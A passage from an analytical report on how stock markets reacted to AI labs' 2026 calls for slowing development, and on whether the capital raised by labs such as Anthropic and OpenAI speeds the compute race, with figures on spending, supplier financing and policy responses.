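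Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg (2026) in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*. If AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centers. If progress slows, they can stop building and collect the income from the ones they already own. Suppose a cloud company generates $100 billion in operating cash and spends $80 billion of it on data centers. Cutting that spending by a quarter would double the cash it has left, from $20 billion to $40 billion, but the companies that supply the data centers would lose a quarter of those sales.

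The gains in software shares support Luria's reading. Investors had feared that AI would replace software companies' products, and slower progress would give the companies longer to adapt. If investors had instead come to fear a catastrophe, they would have had little reason to prefer Adobe to Nvidia. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that communication services, the S&P 500 sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, closed 2.8% higher, so the two companies' morning gains probably grew.

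Investors had plenty of other bad news that day. Oil briefly approached $110 a barrel because a Saudi pipeline was out of service, and the yield on 10-year US government bonds reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years. Traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that Wednesday at 88%. This news can help explain why the market fell, but it explains the split poorly, because higher interest rates normally hurt software companies too.

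Investors may already have been moving money from expensive AI shares into cheaper ones, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Choe writes that AI shares had been under pressure for a while because people thought they had risen too far. If so, Amodei's essay may only have sped up sales that investors were planning anyway.

SoftBank's share price is the closest proxy for OpenAI's value that day, but the essay was not the only possible cause of its fall. In an interview published on the same Saturday as the essay, Altman said OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to sell shares to the public, so SoftBank would have to wait longer for its money even if AI progress didn't slow. Alphabet's and Amazon's share prices are no better a guide to Anthropic's value. Both companies own part of Anthropic and sell it compute, yet one stock rose and the other fell.

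### How long the fall lasted

Chip shares began to recover the next day, when AMD rose 3.5% in early trading, according to International Business Times' *AMD Shares Rebound 3.48% as Chip Stocks Recover* (2026). Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya told clients he saw "no signs of slowing in customer orders". Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Fed begins policy meeting* (2026) reports that Arya raised his forecast for the 2030 chip market from $2.7 trillion to $3.2 trillion. The S&P 500 still fell another 0.45% as investors waited for the Fed's interest rate decision.

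Nvidia fell from $218.29 at the last close before the weekend to $210.96 on Monday. By Wednesday's close it had recovered to $213.90 (*NVIDIA Aktie*, 2026), regaining about 40% of the loss. On Thursday the chip index rose 3.1%, and AMD and Sandisk each gained more than 6%, according to 界面新闻's *美股收盘* (2026). Venema (2026), in *Stocks Soar as Fed Uncertainty Fades*, attributes part of that day's market rise to lower bond yields.

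A German report from September 29, *Nvidia stellt sich bewusst gegen Untergangspropheten* (2026), describes AI shares as still very highly valued, though the debate about AI's dangers had hurt the mood. The S&P 500 reached a record on October 6, so the market as a whole had recovered its loss within about three weeks. Investors may have decided that the labs wouldn't slow down, or good news may have outweighed fears they still had.

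Stocks fell much further later in the autumn, for different reasons. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* that the S&P 500 lost about $8 trillion in the six weeks after its record, as investors wondered whether spending on AI would pay off and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Nvidia rose 33% on the day he returned, about ten times as much as it had fallen on September 14. Headlines from this period can mislead readers looking for the effects of safety proposals. For example, investors sold AI shares in early November over worries about a "slowdown", but AP's *AI stocks lead Wall Street rebound* (2026) used the word to mean weaker business at AI companies.

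### What one trading day can show

Chip shares are volatile enough to fall sharply without any call to slow down. Weeks before the employees' letter, they plunged worldwide on June 23, as ABC News' *Tech stocks are plummeting. Is AI to blame?* (2026) reported. If the chip index's daily movements in 2026 had a standard deviation of 3%, chance alone would produce a fall of 5.9% or more on about six trading days a year. The 3% is an assumption, but a plausible one for such a volatile year.

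Chip stocks usually fall together, so the drops in Nvidia, AMD and Marvell are also closer to one observation than three. The event studies described earlier average over dozens of dates for this reason, but the heads of several rival labs have endorsed a slowdown on only one weekend.

Journalists also have to explain each day's prices by that evening, and a dramatic essay is an obvious explanation. If chip shares had risen 3% on Monday, someone would probably have written that Trump's refusal had reassured investors. The split between chip companies and their customers is better evidence than the headlines, because Luria's argument explains both halves of it. The evidence would be stronger still if an analyst had predicted the split beforehand.

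### Why a slowdown call can lower prices when a warning doesn't

Investors can believe a warning that AI is dangerous and still expect the labs to order just as many chips next year. A credible call to slow down changes that expectation directly. Unlike a risk that threatens every company equally, it also moves money from some companies to others.

Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay offer a rough comparison. Coxon's warning had been public for most of a trading week when Choe wrote that worries about AI shares "jumped to another level" over the weekend of Amodei's essay. Coxon was one employee, while Amodei runs a company that buys enormous amounts of compute, so investors may have responded more to who was speaking than to what he asked for.

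In his essay, Amodei called for a slowdown, but he also warned of danger and said that AI progress had sped up. That last claim could have made labs more valuable. The invented example in the section on financial theory, where the lab starts out worth $0.975 trillion, shows how these effects might combine. If a statement delays transformative AI by two years and adds a 2% risk of ruin, but also raises the lab's chance of success from 5% to 8%, the lab's value rises to $1.04 trillion. If investors already knew about the faster progress, so that the chance stays at 5%, the value falls to $0.84 trillion.

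A shared slowdown might raise a lab's profits. If every lab had halved its spending on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, Anthropic could have saved almost $5 billion without falling behind other labs. The actual saving would have been smaller because many of its contracts require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. It could, however, have used some of the spare chips to serve customers. Competing companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

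Luria doubted that labs were slowing down, because none had announced that it would stop training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he told Roytburg. Dan Ives, another technology analyst, expected other developers to use any pause by OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. He also pointed to China, where the lab Z.AI had raised $5 billion that weekend.

### Money and policy afterwards

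Investors kept offering the American labs money too. OpenAI was later reported to be in talks at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and in November it closed the first part of its round at $1.25 trillion, 47% above its March valuation. OpenAI's cut to its revenue figure in September is a more obvious reason for the lower price than fear of a slowdown, though that fear could have played a part. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November. The September essay clearly didn't cut the labs off from capital, although they might have raised more without it.

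The government's main response came on September 29, when Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit the pace of AI development and, as Gan points out, sets no penalties. Nvidia, whose sales depend on rapid development, therefore gave up little by signing. The market showed no clear reaction to the accord. Stocks hit a record a week later, but that could have had many causes.

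The accord might still make AI safer if its audits lead labs to do more safety work. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to devote 25% of its compute to safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe in a race from 75% to 54%. If the labs also coordinate their pace, the chance falls to about 4%. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but they show why people who want a slowdown found the accord disappointing.

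On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). To pass each limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. Better models have lower perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

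Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push labs toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. Reinforcement learning also needs many chips, so the limit might change how labs use their compute without reducing how much they buy.

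Anthropic's shares were trading by then, so these were the first proposals of this kind that investors could respond to by directly buying or selling shares in a frontier lab. But the prices don't show what investors thought of either proposal, because the jump on November 30 was the second large one in a row, and the drop from the record on December 4 came just before the shares were expected to join the Nasdaq 100.

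## Does the money raised make labs race faster?

Before Anthropic's shares began trading, the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Most of this capital had not yet sped anything up directly, because it had not been spent. It may have helped indirectly, because suppliers are more willing to build data centers for a customer with plenty of cash. Whether capital makes labs faster depends on how soon they can use it to get compute, and on whether they could have paid for that compute without it.

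### Where the money goes

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, estimates in *The finances of AI* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI still spends more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's 2026 compute spending at roughly $50 billion.

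The table uses Epoch AI's breakdown of costs at Anthropic and at two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
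| Research and training compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including everything else | 15% | 23% |
| Everything else | – | 27% | 15% |

Anthropic's column is based on December 2025 press reports. The company later reported a larger loss for the year, so its real expenses were higher and the shares may be somewhat inaccurate. Still, all three labs seem to have spent more on research compute than on anything else, as the feedback loop requires.

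Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other research. A competitor that learns which experiments worked can get similar results for much less, so the money one lab raises can also speed up its competitors.

Labs also need compute to serve customers. Altman said in August 2025 that most of what OpenAI was building was for inference (running finished models for users), and that the company would be "very profitable" if it didn't pay for training (quoted by Willison). But a lab can move many of its chips between serving and research within months, so it may later use capacity it bought for customers to train a new model.

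Hyperscalers pay for much of the construction. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that their capital spending rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and puts 2027 spending at over $1 trillion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the 2026 total at nearly $700 billion. Frontier labs get only part of this capacity. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute, and that the five best-equipped labs together probably used less than half.

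### More money, the same trend

According to Sarma and colleagues, the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, several years before OpenAI was founded. The large funding rounds since 2023 therefore seem to have sustained this trend rather than accelerated it, although a long-run average could hide a recent change.

Keeping the trend going still has a large effect. Assuming a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, a lab with a fixed budget would need more than eight years to increase its compute sixteenfold, while a lab whose compute grows fourfold a year needs two. Capital has probably made AI progress much faster than it would have been if investors had kept budgets at 2019 levels.

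It's less clear that even more money would have made labs move faster in 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. If so, an extra $10 billion that a lab raised by making a bold forecast would mostly go unspent or buy capacity for later years.

A rich lab can still buy some speed. In its third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which cost more than its usual supply. According to Sacra, this was the main reason its margins fell. Rijo reports that an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. A lab with less cash might have waited for cheaper capacity. But the world's supply of chips is limited, so a lab that pays extra to get them sooner often takes them from someone else. The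 frontier labs can keep taking chips from other companies for a while because those companies still use so much of the world's compute.

Of the two big independent labs, OpenAI also depends on investors much more than Anthropic does. Anthropic's customers covered its running costs in the first nine months of 2026, when its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. In the same months of 2025, its operations used $2 billion more than they brought in. (AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge.) OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts described by capefearadvisors. Investors had to cover much of the difference, so a loss of investor confidence would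 slow OpenAI down sooner than Anthropic.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Chip and cloud companies often invest in labs that then buy from them. A deal between Amazon and Anthropic from April 2026, described by the investment company InterCapital, shows how this works:

1. Amazon agreed to invest another $25 billion in Anthropic, with $5 billion up front and the rest later.
2. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services.
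3. Amazon could then plan data centers and chips knowing that it had a large customer for them.
4. Anthropic pays for the capacity with money from customers and investors, including Amazon.
5. Amazon records these payments as revenue. It also profits as a shareholder if Anthropic grows.

This deal is only partly circular, although critics often apply that label to such deals. Even if Anthropic spends all of Amazon's $25 billion on Amazon's cloud, it has to find at least $75 billion elsewhere.

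The arrangement can distort a lab's valuation, though. Suppose $25 billion of cloud services costs Amazon $15 billion to provide, and Anthropic wouldn't otherwise have bought them from Amazon. Amazon then gets $25 billion of shares for $15 billion of chips, buildings and electricity, so it can afford to pay more per share than an ordinary investor would, even if it has no particular view about AGI.

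Supplier financing adds to demand for compute when the lab couldn't have paid for it otherwise. That was probably true in 2023, when Amazon and Google pledged up to $6 billion to Anthropic, which had little revenue. But Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May, so it could probably have bought much of the same capacity without Amazon's investment in April. That investment therefore mainly shifted risk to Amazon, which would now lose the value of its shares as well as its largest compute customer's payments if Anthropic failed.

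These investors have little say over Anthropic's pace. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners hold most of a class of non-voting shares. OpenAI also has close ties to its largest supplier, Microsoft, a major shareholder that received nearly half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025.

The money a lab raises can help fund a competitor. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic rents more than 220,000 graphics chips from the part of SpaceX that includes xAI, a direct rival. The rent is $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. The deal lets Anthropic train and serve its models sooner, and it gives xAI's owner money to spend on its own models.

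### How labs react to one another

Labs rarely admit that they sped something up because of a rival, but OpenAI did in September 2026. On September 1, it heard rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that these rumors, along with a large improvement in an unreleased model, inspired the company to try the model on all the problems that were still open.

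OpenAI first gave different groups of AI agents different problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and solved an easier question about fluids without viscosity (the internal friction that smooths out flow). OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how ordinary fluids move. Roughly 88 hours after the effort began, a group of about 10,000 agents proved that a smooth flow can break down.

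The rumor was about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. It was partly wrong, because they had solved a version of the easier problem. Buckmaster gives a different account of how OpenAI's effort started. He told Scientific American that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem, and that the team changed its approach after hearing about his work. In both accounts, OpenAI changed what it was doing within days of hearing about a competitor's progress.

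Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that all the text OpenAI's agents produced would have cost about $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. This is less than three hours of OpenAI's estimated compute spending for 2026. The company didn't need to raise money to respond, because earlier funding had already paid for the chips. The effort redirected compute to a demonstration, and there's no evidence that it made the next model arrive sooner. It did give OpenAI a new capability claim, since the announcement said it was important to inform the world about the pace of AI progress.

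Altman has also considered how a release could slow rivals down. In the October 2022 email that was evidence in Musk's lawsuit, he proposed releasing a language model about as good as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, or anyone else did. He thought this would make new efforts harder to fund. The email shows that Altman expected funding to affect rivals' speed, but his idea wasn't tested at the time because OpenAI didn't release a model of this kind until 2025. Stability AI announced $101 million of new funding about two weeks after he wrote the email.

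The following month OpenAI revived a chatbot project it had shelved and released ChatGPT. Forbes reported that OpenAI changed its mind after its more specialized products failed to catch on internally and tools like Stable Diffusion became popular. Mallaby attributes the decision to a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. Neither explanation involves a rival's forecast about AGI.

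Google's response to ChatGPT is one of the clearest examples of a lab speeding up. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and moved teams to AI products. On February 6, 2023, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, a day before Microsoft presented a search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Bard got a fact about a telescope wrong in its first advertisement, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% in a day. Google had built similar models earlier but hesitated to release them, so it first sped up their release. It already had plenty of money. OpenAI had hardly promoted ChatGPT, so a popular product evidently put more pressure on Google than years of talk about superintelligence had.

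Even an explicit promise to hurry can be hard to verify. When DeepSeek's cheap model alarmed investors in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but Altman had already said on January 17 that it would come out in a couple of weeks. This is why Ding recommends comparing a lab's actions with its earlier schedule. He notes that OpenAI gave more security researchers access to its tools shortly after Anthropic's Mythos warning, but public records can't show whether the warning was the cause. Giving them more access also doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI was racing.

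### Talk of a race with China

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that companies might build a trillion-dollar computing cluster by 2030, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He expected the government to take over the effort eventually. He then started an investment fund with the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by mid-2025.

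Here a claim about transformative AI attracted capital unusually directly, because the essay was effectively the fund's investment case. But the money may not have sped up AI development. The fund mainly bought shares in listed companies, such as chip makers and power suppliers, and buyers of existing shares pay the previous owner rather than the company. Such purchases help the company only if they raise the share price and the company then sells new shares. Sarma and colleagues cite the essay as an example of a view that they say "drives capital expenditure and security concerns", but they don't measure how much.

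Aschenbrenner's language soon appeared in official documents too. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to develop AGI. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, which promised faster permits for data centers and power plants. The labs had encouraged this. In March 2025 Anthropic told the government it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027. OpenAI warned that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese companies could train on copyrighted material and American ones couldn't.

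These requests show that labs use race talk to ask for things other than investment. It's harder to show that the talk changed policy, because American officials were worried about Chinese technology before most of them had heard of OpenAI. Congress approved about $52 billion for the chip industry in July 2022, and the government introduced the first broad controls on exports of AI chips to China that October, before ChatGPT came out in late November.

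Direct government spending on the labs has been small compared with private investment. In July 2025 the Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together, the contracts are worth at most about 0.5% of what hyperscalers spent in the first quarter of 2026. Faster permits could matter more than these contracts if labs can't get enough electricity. The argument about China also helped prevent a slowdown, since it was Trump's reason for refusing to support one.

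Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The Chinese companies could still be a competitive threat, because following costs less than leading. But the gap resembles the situation in 1983, when American officials pointed to Japan to win funding even though they thought it was behind in computing.

### Would companies spend this much anyway?

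Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as a year earlier. Axios reported in April that even record spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. That demand is a good reason to build more capacity, whatever anyone says about AGI. But it explains spending on inference better than spending on research, because customers pay for models that already exist. A lab that spends billions on the next model has to believe the model will be worth much more.

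Some progress would also have happened on smaller budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. This implies that each unit of compute could do almost 1.8 times as much work. Greater efficiency hasn't reduced the labs' need for money, though, because people use more AI as it gets cheaper, and total spending keeps rising.

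Companies may also spend because they fear falling behind. Sarma and colleagues suggest that a firm might invest even if it doesn't believe transformative AI is close, because falling behind a competitor that built it first would be catastrophic. The firm could develop this fear from seeing the competitor's products. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. A lab that thinks this way would want to raise more money whenever its rivals did, even if nobody made any public claims.

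But companies learn what their competitors plan to do partly from public claims, so fear is to some extent part of the feedback loop, not a separate explanation. Sarma and colleagues say that the companies investing the most often make the boldest forecasts, and that their forecasts and spending reinforce each other, so neither is independent evidence for the other. They compare AI forecasts to Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation about how fast chips improve, which the chip industry turned into a schedule. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the schedule.

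Their review isn't entirely consistent about this. It rates capital investment as a highly robust signal about AGI timelines, on a scale meant to account for a signal's independence. If spending and forecasts reinforce each other, that rating is too high.

### What slows the labs down

A lab with enough money to build data centers may still be unable to get the electricity to run them. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion to build, so the $131 billion Anthropic held would have paid for three. But a Stanford course page that uses Epoch AI's data lists energy as the current bottleneck, with energy capacity growing 15% a year while chip production grows 45%. When power or chips are scarce, additional investment raises prices before it raises output. Some of the money goes to suppliers, who may use it to expand, but power plants and chip factories take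 years to build. A claim that attracts investment today might therefore have its main effect on AI progress in 2029.

Debt could also slow the race. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations. Companies in that position have to borrow or use up their savings. Labs also rely on borrowing by others, and Park describes a $15 billion financing package for a data center for Anthropic in Hubbard, Texas. Lenders have less reason than shareholders to care about forecasts of AGI, because a lender gets only the agreed interest even if AI transforms the economy and may lose most of its money if the data center stands empty.

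Anthropic also has to publish its results every quarter now. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes the kind of numbers that might lead shareholders to demand less spending. Anthropic's founders control enough votes to ignore such demands, but a lower share price would make raising money again more expensive. Investors put some pressure on labs even before the listing. In April, Axios cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because it spent so heavily on compute, while Anthropic had shown more discipline.

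Spending on safety could slow a lab too, if it uses chips and researchers that would otherwise go to making models more capable. None of the accounts in the table lists safety spending separately. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that labs invest too little in safety research because they pay all the costs up front, while their competitors can use many of the results for free. In his view, the race for market share makes this worse by rewarding research that wins customers. A lab that raises more money can afford more safety research, but the money doesn't change these incentives.
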